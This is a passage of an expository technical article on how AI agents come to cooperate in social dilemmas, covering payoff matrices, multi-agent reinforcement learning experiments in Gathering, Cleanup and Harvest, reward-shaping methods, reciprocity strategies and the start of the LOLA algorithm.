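# How AI agents come to cooperate: changing objectives, compromise, coalitions and social feedback

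## Social dilemmas and what counts as social feedback

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. In overfishing, the textbook case, each boat profits from a bigger catch, but the fleet as a whole ruins the fishery. Social dilemmas can also arise among AI agents, which are systems that choose actions to pursue an objective. An agent usually acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and agents with different principals can easily have conflicting objectives. An agent whose objective covers only its own results has no reason to accept a worse result to improve anyone else's.

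Research on how such agents come to cooperate draws on game theory, economics, evolutionary biology and machine learning. In *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) distinguish team problems, where all agents receive the same reward, from mixed-motive problems, where each agent has its own. Social dilemmas are mixed-motive problems in which individual incentives conflict with the group's interest. Du and colleagues conclude that training each agent on its own reward is unlikely to give good results in social dilemmas, and that cooperation typically requires an additional mechanism.

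Many of the candidate mechanisms work through social feedback, meaning any consequence for an agent that depends on how other agents respond to what it did. Examples include a fine, a returned favour and a refusal to deal again. A fisher who empties their own private pond and then goes hungry has not received social feedback, because the hunger didn't depend on anyone else's response.

### Two games in numbers

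Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoff, and the same table applies to the other.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gets a player 5 instead of 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the co-player defects. Since defecting is better either way, two players who reason like this get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of policies where no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

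Game theorists label the four payoffs $T$ (temptation, 5), $R$ (reward, 3), $P$ (punishment, 1) and $S$ (the sucker's payoff, 0). *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses these letters to define when a two-player game is a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection ($R > P$), being exploited ($R > S$) and taking turns at exploiting each other ($2R > T + S$; here 6 against 5). There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed ($T > R$), fear ($P > S$) or both. The prisoner's dilemma has both. Stag Hunt has only fear, so a player who is confident that its partner will cooperate does best by cooperating too. Chicken has only greed, so the same confidence gives a player a reason to defect.

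The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran with human subjects, four players receive 20 tokens each. A player keeps some and puts the rest, $g_i$, into a common project, which pays 0.4 per token to every player, whether or not that player contributed:

$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)$$

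Each token contributed is worth 1.6 to the group but 0.4 to the contributor, who would have had 1 by keeping it. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 per token, whatever the others do.

| Other players who contribute all 20 | Payoff for contributing 20 | Payoff for contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Free-riding, which means taking the benefit of others' cooperation without contributing, earns 12 more than contributing in every row. Yet four contributors get 32 each, compared with 20 each for four free-riders. Human players drift towards free-riding. In the last of ten rounds, when players had no way to punish one another, between 53 and 75 percent of Fehr and Gächter's subjects contributed nothing and the rest gave little.

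Played once, neither game leaves room for social feedback. The players move simultaneously and the game ends before anyone can answer. (Repetition changes this, because a defection today can cost a partner's cooperation tomorrow.)

### Agents that learn

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. In both games it amounts to a single choice, but learning agents need a richer policy. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy towards whatever brought more reward over time. The reward is its objective during training. When a language-model agent is in use, its objective is instead the goals and instructions in its prompt.

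Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once, and its usual mathematical setting is the Markov game. The world is in some state $s$. Every agent observes part of that state and picks an action; the state and the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ together fix the probabilities of the next state, and each agent $i$ collects its own reward $r_i(s, \mathbf{a})$. Agent $i$ learns to maximise the expected value of

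$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away counts for a bit over a third of an immediate one. The prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game with only one state.

The simplest way to train such a group is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats its co-players as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the co-players are learning too, a problem Du and colleagues discuss as non-stationarity. These changes are also a weak form of social feedback. If one agent grabs resources and another learns to retaliate as a result, the first agent's returns fall and its policy changes, even though its algorithm doesn't represent the other as an agent.

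### The experiments of 2017

Leibo and colleagues objected to the matrix games because they treat cooperation as a single move. Cooperation usually takes many steps and comes in degrees, and an agent has to learn how to cooperate while also learning whether to. They proposed instead the sequential social dilemma, a social dilemma set in a Markov game. To test whether a world qualifies, the researcher measures some behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and classes policies below one threshold as cooperative and policies above another as defecting. The researcher then plays sampled policies against each other, averages the returns into a two-by-two table, and checks whether the table satisfies the inequalities on $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$.

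They then put pairs of independent learners into two simple grid worlds. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, and a collected apple grows back after a set delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is out of the game for a set time. Hitting the other player earns no direct reward and only lets the shooter collect apples alone for a while.

The researchers varied how quickly apples regrew and how long a removed player stayed out of the game. After 40 million training steps, agents used the beam heavily where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and much less where apples were plentiful or removal was brief. When learning changed the rate of beam use, it nearly always increased it. Where apples regrow so fast that one agent cannot pick them all, removing a rival brings no benefit, so the low beam use there was not a sign of restraint.

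In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are within it. Raising either the radius or the bonus for a joint capture produced more joint captures. Some pairs found each other first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

When Leibo and colleagues reduced Gathering and Wolfpack to payoff tables, both yielded prisoner's dilemmas, and Wolfpack also yielded Chicken and Stag Hunt. Giving the agents larger neural networks made them more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, a difference that the tables alone would not lead a theorist to expect. The researchers suggest that the extra capacity helped agents learn the harder skill in each world, since aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting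 as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone.

Counterintuitively, agents that gave future rewards more weight defected more readily in both worlds. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival brings rewards only later.

These experiments used tiny networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default, and only two agents at a time, so we can infer little about modern systems from the particular thresholds at which aggression appeared. A more durable observation is that whether learners cooperate depends on which behaviour they can learn as well as on the payoffs.

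### Cleanup and Harvest

Later work moved to larger groups, mostly in two worlds. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, set out the rules for five players. In both worlds, the only positive reward is 1 for each apple eaten, and every agent has a beam that subtracts 50 from its target's reward and 1 from the reward of the agent using it. Both worlds are still in use. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested language-model agents in extended versions of them.

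In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow in a field. Waste keeps accumulating in a river some distance away, and the more there is, the slower the apples grow. They stop growing once waste covers 40 percent of the river. Each episode starts past that point, so no agent can eat until one leaves the field to clean the river. That agent can't pick apples while it cleans, but the agents that stayed in the field eat the apples that grow as a result.

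In Harvest, an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. The chance per time step is 0.05 with three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none, so a stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends. This creates a dilemma, because an agent that leaves the last few apples in a patch protects everyone's future supply, but any other agent can eat them.

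Cleanup is thus a public goods dilemma and Harvest a commons dilemma. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) adds that the burden in Cleanup is uneven, because only some agents do the cleaning but all benefit, while in Harvest every agent faces the same temptation to overharvest. A remedy that works in one game may well have no effect in the other.

A two-by-two table can't describe a game with five players, so Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram, which plots what one player gets from cooperating and from defecting for each possible number of cooperators among the others. (The public goods table above gives the numbers for such a diagram, with two parallel lines 12 apart.) A world is a sequential social dilemma if a player gets more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it cooperates and is exploited by defectors, and if a player gets more by defecting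 than by cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. To draw the lines for Cleanup, the team took away some agents' ability to clean. For Harvest, they barred some agents from picking in sparse areas. They then trained the agents and compared returns. Both worlds met the definition, and ordinary agents, each learning from its own reward, failed to reach good group outcomes in either.

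An earlier version of Harvest shows in the most detail how that failure unfolds. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) first trained one agent alone, and it learned to harvest sustainably, which showed that the task was learnable. They then trained twelve independent learners together. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered, ate the apples they came across, and left the stock healthy. Once they became good at harvesting, they stripped the map of apples about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

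Returns began to recover around episode 1500 and eventually rose slightly above their original level. This happened because the agents learned to use a beam that removes its target for 25 steps, not because they learned moderation. With so many agents out of play at any moment, the apples had time to regrow.

### Three ways an objective can change

The agents' behaviour changed a great deal during these 2017 experiments, but their objectives stayed the same. People who describe agents as "becoming cooperative" often don't distinguish between a change in behaviour and a change in objective.

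One way to change an agent's objective is to change its reward during training. Hughes and colleagues, for instance, add an intrinsic reward to the extrinsic reward that comes from the world, and the agent learns from the sum. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes a blunter option among its baselines, which is to give all agents one common reward. In the public goods game, if each player's reward is the average of the four payoffs, contributing a token raises the contributor's reward by 0.15 instead of lowering it by 0.6. The project still returns 0.4 per token to each player, but the agents no longer face a dilemma.

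A language-model agent's written goal can change during use, without retraining. A principal may edit the instructions, or the agent may rewrite them, perhaps after reading another agent's instructions.

In the remaining route, someone copies or redeploys the agents that did well, which shifts the average objective in the population without changing any individual agent. This can easily work against cooperation. In a public goods group with two contributors and two free-riders, the contributors earn 16 each and the free-riders earn 36 each. If someone chooses which agents to copy based only on scores within that group, the next generation will contain more free-riders.

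Much cooperation requires no change in an agent's objective. An agent that cares only about its own reward may stop attacking because its co-player has learned to hit back, or may cooperate today because it will meet the same partner tomorrow. The language-model agents in *OpenSocialJax* keep the same prompt throughout and rewrite only their notes on what they have learned, so their behavior can change from trial to trial while their stated goal stays the same.

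Cooperation can look the same from outside whether an agent is selfish and responding to social feedback or has an objective that gives weight to others. If the feedback stops, the selfish agent's cooperation should fade, whereas the other agent still has a reason to cooperate, at the risk that a co-player takes advantage of it.

### What "cooperation emerges" has to mean

The phrase is common in this literature and, left vague, it is nearly impossible to refute. Three conditions make it testable.

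No central designer may impose the cooperation. This is a matter of degree, since somebody always chooses the world and the learning algorithm. But giving every agent a common reward builds cooperation in, whereas agents that can fine one another, at some loss to themselves, must still learn whether to do so.

In a social dilemma, an agent must still be able to gain by defecting. Peace among Gathering agents with plenty of apples does not meet this condition, because they have little to gain from aggression. The gain must be measured in the environment's own rewards, before other agents respond. If defection were still profitable after they responded, a competent learner would eventually defect and cooperation would not last, but social feedback may remove the profit. A researcher can check for the initial gain by holding the co-players' behaviour fixed and substituting a defector, much as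 Hughes and colleagues did to draw their diagrams.

Cooperation must also persist while the agents keep learning. Perolat's twelve agents had a healthy commons and high returns for about 900 episodes, but only because they had not yet learned to harvest well. If the experiment had stopped then, these results could have been mistaken for successful cooperation.

Returns later recovered because agents kept knocking one another out of the game, which preserved the apples. Even lasting returns are therefore a poor measure of cooperation, so Guo and colleagues record conduct separately from reward in *SocialJax*. They count the river squares that agents clean in Cleanup and the apples that agents leave unpicked in Harvest.

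## Changing what an agent is rewarded for

An agent that defects because its reward covers only its own results may cooperate if a designer adds other agents' results to that reward. It still maximises its own reward, but the reward now rises when its co-players do well. In the simplest version, the agent receives its own payoff plus its partner's payoff times a weight $w$:

$$u = r_{\text{own}} + w\, r_{\text{partner}}$$

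At $w = 0$ the agent is selfish, and at $w = 1$ a point for its partner counts as much as a point for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the agent's reward becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $3 + 3w$ | $5w$ |
| Agent defects | $5$ | $1 + w$ |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when $3 + 3w \geq 5$, or $w \geq 2/3$. If the partner defects, cooperating is better when $5w \geq 1 + w$, or $w \geq 1/4$. So $w$ must be at least 2/3 for cooperation to be the best move whatever the partner does, and below 1/4 the agent always defects.

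When $w$ is between 1/4 and 2/3, the agent's best reply is to do the opposite of its partner, as in the game of Chicken. Two agents with identical, moderately generous rewards can therefore settle into an equilibrium where one exploits the other. With $w = 0.5$ for both, for example, one can defect and get 5 while the other cooperates and gets nothing. The exploited agent has no reason to switch, because its modified reward is 2.5 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting.

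The threshold depends on the game. In the four-player public goods game, a player loses 0.6 for each token they contribute, and each of the other three gains 0.4. If $w$ multiplies the sum of the others' payoffs in the player's reward, contributing is worthwhile when $1.2w \geq 0.6$, so a weight of 1/2 is enough whatever the others do.

A weighted sum takes no account of how payoffs are divided. With equal weights, 5 for one agent and 1 for the other is as good as 3 each. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, add an exponent $\rho$ to correct this:

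$$u = \left(\alpha\, r_{\text{own}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{partner}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

When $\rho = 1$, the formula is the ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of $\rho$ penalise inequality. With equal weights and $\rho = -1$, payoffs of 3 and 3 still give a value of 3, but payoffs of 5 and 1 give about 1.7. Wei and colleagues applied the formula to long-run returns because agents rarely collect rewards at the same moment. In Cleanup and Harvest, their agents earned more reward as a group, and divided it more equally, than either selfish learners or agents with the inequity-averse reward described next.

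### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues took their intrinsic reward from a model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With $N$ players, agent $i$ receives

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\left[\alpha_i \sum_{j:\, r_j > r_i} (r_j - r_i) + \beta_i \sum_{j:\, r_j < r_i} (r_i - r_j)\right]$$

The $\alpha$ term penalizes agent $i$ for each co-player who is ahead of it, and the $\beta$ term penalizes it for each who is behind. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt.

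In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with guilt gets $5 - 5\beta$ for defecting on a cooperator, which is worse than the 3 from mutual cooperation once $\beta$ exceeds 0.4. Against a defector, it still does best to defect. Enough guilt therefore turns the game into a Stag Hunt, where the best reply is to match the partner. Envy doesn't reduce the temptation to defect, and it makes the payoff from being exploited even worse. It can help only if the agent has a way to lower the payoff of whoever is ahead.

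In Cleanup and Harvest, agents can fine each other with a beam that takes 1 from the reward of the agent using it and 50 from the target's. The best results in the team's search came at $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. At that level of envy, an agent in a group of five loses 1.25 for each apple a co-player is ahead of it, so fining leaves the agent better off once the target is a few apples ahead.

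Since agents eat apples at different times, the team compares running totals that fade, $e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$, where $\lambda$ helps set how fast they fade. An apple stays in the total for many steps and the penalty recurs at each step, which helps explain how a $\beta$ as small as 0.05 could matter.

In Cleanup, guilt raised the collective return well above that of selfish learners. In groups of five guilty agents, two ended up doing most of the cleaning. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt, because it produces apples for those who are behind. Envy had no such benefit in Cleanup, because fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

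The pattern reversed in Harvest, where guilt helped a little and envy helped a lot. Envy had this effect even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent fined the others for overharvesting. But the group lost a large amount of reward to the fines, which offset much of the gain from collecting more apples.

Delaying the penalties removed the benefit. The damage from a dirty river or a stripped patch arrives long after the act, so learners have trouble connecting the two. Envy and guilt penalise the act (or prompt a fine for it) almost immediately. Part of their success therefore comes from making long-term consequences easier to learn, rather than from fairness as such.

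Another of the team's experiments comes close to isolating the effect of changing the objective. Two agents sat in separate rooms, and one could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other. Selfish agents didn't press it. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, although doing so could only reduce their own supply of apples and the recipient could do nothing in return. When envious agents were given a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, they pressed it, also for no material gain. This suggests that a reward that depends on other agents' outcomes can make an agent spiteful as well as generous.

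### Rewarding influence over others

All these rewards require an agent to know what the others are earning. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by rewarding an agent for changing what its co-players do. Agent $k$ receives $\alpha e + \beta c$, where $e$ is the reward from the environment, $c$ is the agent's influence on its co-players, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are here the weights.

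To compute $k$'s influence on agent $j$, the algorithm takes the probabilities of $j$'s possible actions given what $k$ actually did. It then substitutes other actions that $k$ might have taken, recomputes $j$'s probabilities for each, and averages them according to how likely $k$ was to take each action. That average describes how $j$ would act without taking $k$ into account. Influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between $j$'s actual probabilities and this average:

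$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\left[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\big\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\right]$$

Suppose $j$ heads north with probability 0.9 if $k$ moves and 0.1 if $k$ stays still, and $k$ moves half the time. On average, $j$ heads north with probability 0.5, so $k$'s influence when it moves is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. If $j$ ignored $k$, this influence would be zero.

In both Cleanup and Harvest, groups rewarded for influence eventually earned significantly more than ordinary learners, and more than agents that could see one another's actions but received no influence reward. In one Cleanup run, the influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a co-player could tell from its movement that there was an apple outside the co-player's field of view.

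However, the formula doesn't include anyone else's welfare. An agent that used its beam to scare co-players away from a patch would also be changing their behaviour, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence could be non-cooperative. Their best answer is to reward influence only through a separate message channel. The listener learns to act from environmental reward alone, so it should ignore messages that don't help it. In Cleanup, the best setting rewarded the message-sending part of the network only for influence. In another version, each agent learns to predict its co-players' actions and estimates its own influence from those predictions, so it doesn't need access to their policies.

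### Letting training set the weights

The methods so far depend on weights that researchers found by trial and error. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) replaces the fixed formula for envy and guilt with a tiny neural network that takes every player's recent or expected rewards and outputs an intrinsic reward. Each agent's policy learns quickly, by ordinary reinforcement learning, from the sum of this intrinsic reward and the environment's reward. An evolutionary algorithm changes the reward network more slowly, by copying the more successful networks and slightly mutating their weights.

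Evolutionary theory predicts that this will fail if every agent has its own reward network and meets partners at random, because generous agents earn less than those that exploit them. Wang and colleagues therefore gave all five players in an episode the same reward network and scored that network by the group's total return, while scoring each policy by its own agent's return. They report that this resolved the social dilemmas in both Cleanup and Harvest without a hand-designed intrinsic reward.

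Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA), from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, instead changes how policies learn from the rewards. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) contrasts it with reward shaping for that reason. Training normally moves a policy's parameters against the gradient of a loss, which here is the negative of reward. AgA replaces that gradient with

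$$\tilde{\xi} = \xi_c + \lambda\left(\xi + H_c^{T}\xi_c\right)$$

where $\xi_c$ is the gradient of a collective loss, $\xi$ contains the gradients of the agents' individual losses, and $H_c$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the collective loss. With $\lambda$ positive, the term $H_c^T\xi_c$ draws the parameters towards a point where the collective loss is flat. A flat point may be a peak of the loss instead of a valley, so the sign of $\lambda$ has to vary. Writing $h$ for $H_c^T\xi_c$, AgA picks the sign that satisfies

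$$\lambda\,\langle \xi_c, h\rangle\left(\langle \xi, h\rangle + \|h\|^2\right) \geq 0$$

Li and colleagues prove that, close to flat points, this rule turns the update towards stable ones and away from unstable ones.

In a two-player public goods game, AgA achieved a total payoff of 2.90 out of a possible 3, compared with 2.81 for training on the collective loss alone and 2.32 for training on individual losses. In Cleanup, AgA's collective reward was 105.15, about 56 percent above the next-best method, and in Harvest it was 33.55 points above the next best. Each training step took two to three times as long as an ordinary one, but AgA needed far fewer steps in the public goods game.

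These gains are large, but the Cleanup and Harvest figures come from only three runs per method. In those worlds, AgA's collective loss also included a fairness term that most of the other methods apparently lacked, which may explain part of the difference. The claim that AgA respects individual interests is also weaker than it sounds, because whenever the rule makes $\lambda$ negative, it reverses the individual gradients along with everything else in the brackets, and agents step away from what would benefit them individually.

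In Xia and Herrmann's *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent has its own weights on several objectives, which in the experiments are completing a task and saving energy. The algorithm adjusts these weights by meta-gradient, which means it calculates how a small change in the weights would have altered the result of the next learning step. It updates the policies using the current weights, collects new experience, scores that experience with a fixed team-wide weighting, and shifts each agent's weights in the direction that would have improved the score. In the dynamic version, a small network sets the weights at every step from what the agent currently observes, so an agent might prioritize saving energy at one moment and the task at the next.

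The dynamic version beat the same approach without learned preferences by 0.4 to 1.6 percent on four tasks, measured by hypervolume, which rates the range and quality of the trade-offs a method can reach. These gains are about the size of the variation between runs, or smaller. The agents all received the same team reward, so they faced no social dilemma, and their weights applied to objectives rather than to one another's payoffs. The mechanism could in principle learn a $w$ that depends on the situation. If $w$ were 0.7 with a cooperator and 0 with a defector, an agent's best reply would be to match its partner, as it is with guilt, but Xia and Herrmann did not test anything like this.

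Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, go further and train agents on a learned reward in place of the environment's. Their system, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP), scores whole episodes of Harvest on a social metric such as total reward or equality. It then trains a reward model, shared by all the agents, to predict which of two episodes scored higher. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the sums of predicted rewards over episodes $x$ and $y$, the model's probability that $x$ is better is

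$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}$$

Each agent then learns from the reward that the model predicts for its own observation and action.

With PPO, a standard learning algorithm, agents rewarded only for eating apples stripped the map and never recovered, while MARP agents reached stable cooperation. In one of two variants, the reward model had learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one near others, although nobody had programmed it with how apples regrow. But the baseline was weak. When Caftory and colleagues used an older algorithm and trained for much longer, selfish agents did recover, as Perolat's team had found. They tested MARP in only one world, with similar agents and an automatic scorer that never made mistakes, and they describe it as a proof of concept.

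### Who would choose such a reward

In nearly all of these experiments, one team of researchers set every agent's reward. When agents belong to different principals, each principal has to decide whether to give its own agent a generous reward. Suppose two principals choose between $w = 0$ and $w = 0.7$ before their agents play the prisoner's dilemma once. Two agents at 0.7 earn 3 each, and two selfish agents earn 1 each. If only one agent is at 0.7, it still cooperates and earns 0, while the selfish agent earns 5. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the principals face the same prisoner's dilemma that the weights were meant to remove.

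A company that runs every agent in a warehouse doesn't have this problem because it cares about their combined performance. When agents have separate principals, a principal can benefit from rewarding its agent for generosity if others can see that reward and respond to it. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this by grouping agents with others that had recently cooperated to a similar degree, but they note that honest signals of cooperativeness are not normally available in such environments.

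In *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) object to methods that require agents to take part or to share private information. In their scheme, each agent keeps its own policy, and training pulls the policies of agents that volunteer towards shared policies that aim for high average reward and equality. They report that agents that opted out earned less for themselves. If this held generally, selfish principals would have a reason to join. But in the three resource-sharing scenarios where they compared total returns, independent learners did as well as the federation. Principals have less reason to join where selfish behaviour already works that well.

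Separate principals also have to agree on units for measuring welfare. A simulator can count apples for everyone, but a real principal would probably have to report what an outcome is worth to it. If it tripled its figures, a partner's weight of 0.25 on those figures would act like 0.75. The influence reward avoids this problem only because it doesn't measure welfare.

### When one selfish agent joins

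In the public goods game, four agents with $w = 0.6$ all contribute and get 32 each. If a selfish agent replaces one of them, it contributes nothing and gets 44, while the other three get 24 each. Those three keep contributing because, at that weight, contributing is their best choice whatever the others do. The group still does better than it would if nobody contributed.

Guilt has the opposite weakness, because it deters free-riding less when others already free-ride. When all four players contribute, one who stops gains 12 tokens but moves 20 ahead of each of the other three, so guilt deters it if $\beta$ is at least 0.6. If one player already free-rides, a guilty agent who stops contributing gets ahead of only two others, and $\beta$ must be at least 0.9. With two free-riders, it must be at least 1.8. At $\beta = 0.7$, full cooperation is an equilibrium among four guilty agents, but it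 unravels if a selfish agent replaces one of them. This fits what Hughes and colleagues found in Cleanup, where guilty agents were "quite exploitable" and guilt worked only when they made up a large proportion of the group.

Envy works better when the other agents are selfish, since one envious agent could keep four selfish ones in check in Harvest. Its changed objective leads it to fine them, which is a form of social feedback, but the fines lower everyone's rewards.

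### How much is left to emerge

If a designer sets $w$ to 0.7 in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperation follows from arithmetic instead of emerging. Hughes and colleagues similarly object that training every agent on the group's total reward assumes away the question of how individuals become altruistic. This training also has a practical drawback, because an agent is rewarded for things its co-players did and may learn little about its own contribution.

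In richer worlds, the reward determines much less of what agents do. The designer gives them a reason to cooperate, and they have to discover how. With the guilt term, two agents learned to clean while three picked apples, and Jaques's influencer learned to signal by standing still, though neither reward specified these behaviors. Wang and colleagues also removed the hand-picked weights by evolving the reward, but they still chose to score reward networks by the group's return, and that choice accounts for much of the cooperation.

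Caftory and colleagues don't see this as a problem. They argue that researchers should steer collective behaviour towards chosen goals instead of only watching what emerges. That seems right for an engineer who controls every agent, since cooperation is just as useful when it is designed. But the choice of goal is then critical. When Caftory and colleagues optimised for total reward alone, equality steadily declined in one of their two variants, and it stayed high only after they added equality to the metric.

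## Reciprocity between agents that learn

Selfish agents can also cooperate without changes to their rewards if they expect to meet again. An agent that defects gains now but loses later, when its co-player responds. Game theorists call this direct reciprocity.

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with no known last round, and each discounts later payoffs by a factor of $\delta$ per round. This factor works like the discount factor $\gamma$, but it can also include the chance of meeting again. An agent that values a payoff in the next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now, and has an 80 percent chance of keeping the same partner, has $\delta = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$.

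The easiest strategy to analyse is permanent retaliation, also known as grim trigger. A player cooperates until its co-player defects, and from then on it always defects. If both players use this strategy, each earns $R$ in every round, which is worth $R/(1-\delta)$ in total. A player that defects earns $T$ once and $P$ in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad \delta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

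With the example payoffs, the threshold is $(5-3)/(5-1) = 0.5$. At $\delta = 0.9$, continued cooperation is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. At $\delta = 0.4$, cooperation is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the threat no longer deters defection. The threat is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

The argument fails if the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both players defect. Their choices in the round before then can't change what happens in the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

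### Tit-for-tat and the cost of mistakes

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. It became famous through computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which submitted strategies played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that tit-for-tat won on total score without outscoring any opponent. It can't outscore an opponent because it never defects first. Against a constant defector, it loses the first round 0 to 5 and ties the rest. But the tournaments ranked strategies by total score, and tit-for-tat earns 3 per round with any partner willing to cooperate.

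Tit-for-tat also forgives, which makes it a weaker deterrent than permanent retaliation. A player can defect once, cooperate through one round of punishment, and then return to mutual cooperation. The player gets $5 + 0\delta$ over those two rounds instead of $3 + 3\delta$, so $\delta$ has to be at least 2/3 to deter this.

Mistakes do more damage to tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection a round later, just as the first returns to cooperating. They then take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 each per round. Another accident may restore cooperation or lead to constant defection. Over a long game with occasional mistakes by either player, they spend half the time taking turns, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting, for an average of 2.25. This holds however rare the mistakes are, because only another mistake can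 restore cooperation. If the players instead retaliate permanently after any defection, a single accident ends cooperation for good.

Generous tit-for-tat reduces the damage by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they made different ones. After an accident, two such players both defect once and then return to cooperation. But one round of mutual defection is a light punishment that deters defection only if $\delta \geq (T-R)/(R-P)$. With the example payoffs, this threshold is 1, so the strategy does not deter any player that discounts the future at all.

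Even very patient players may never cooperate. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) cites the folk theorem, a classical result which implies that the repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. Constant defection is one of them. If the co-player will always defect, a player who cooperates gets 0 instead of 1 in that round and doesn't change what the co-player does later.

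### Why ordinary learners end in defection

Foerster's team tested whether learning agents find a cooperative equilibrium on their own. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Such a policy can express tit-for-tat, permanent retaliation or constant defection. Each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator −3. These payoffs also allow a cooperative equilibrium when the discount factor is at least 0.5, and the agents' was 0.96. But over 50 runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost constant defection.

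These are independent learners, which Foerster and colleagues call naive. Each makes small changes to its policy that would raise its return if the co-player's policy stayed fixed. At the start, the co-player acts roughly at random, so its next move hardly depends on what the agent just did. Defecting against an unresponsive partner earns a higher reward in every round, so both agents shift towards defection. Soon each faces a defector, and defecting is the best response to a defector too.

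A naive learner trained against a fixed tit-for-tat player could learn to cooperate, because the retaliation would be part of the policy it was adapting to. But its update doesn't account for how its own retaliation would change what the co-player learns, so neither it nor a partner that learns the same way has much reason to start retaliating.

### Differentiating through the co-player's learning

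Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, adds this missing effect. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the agents' expected returns. A naive learner with step size $\alpha$ makes the update

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

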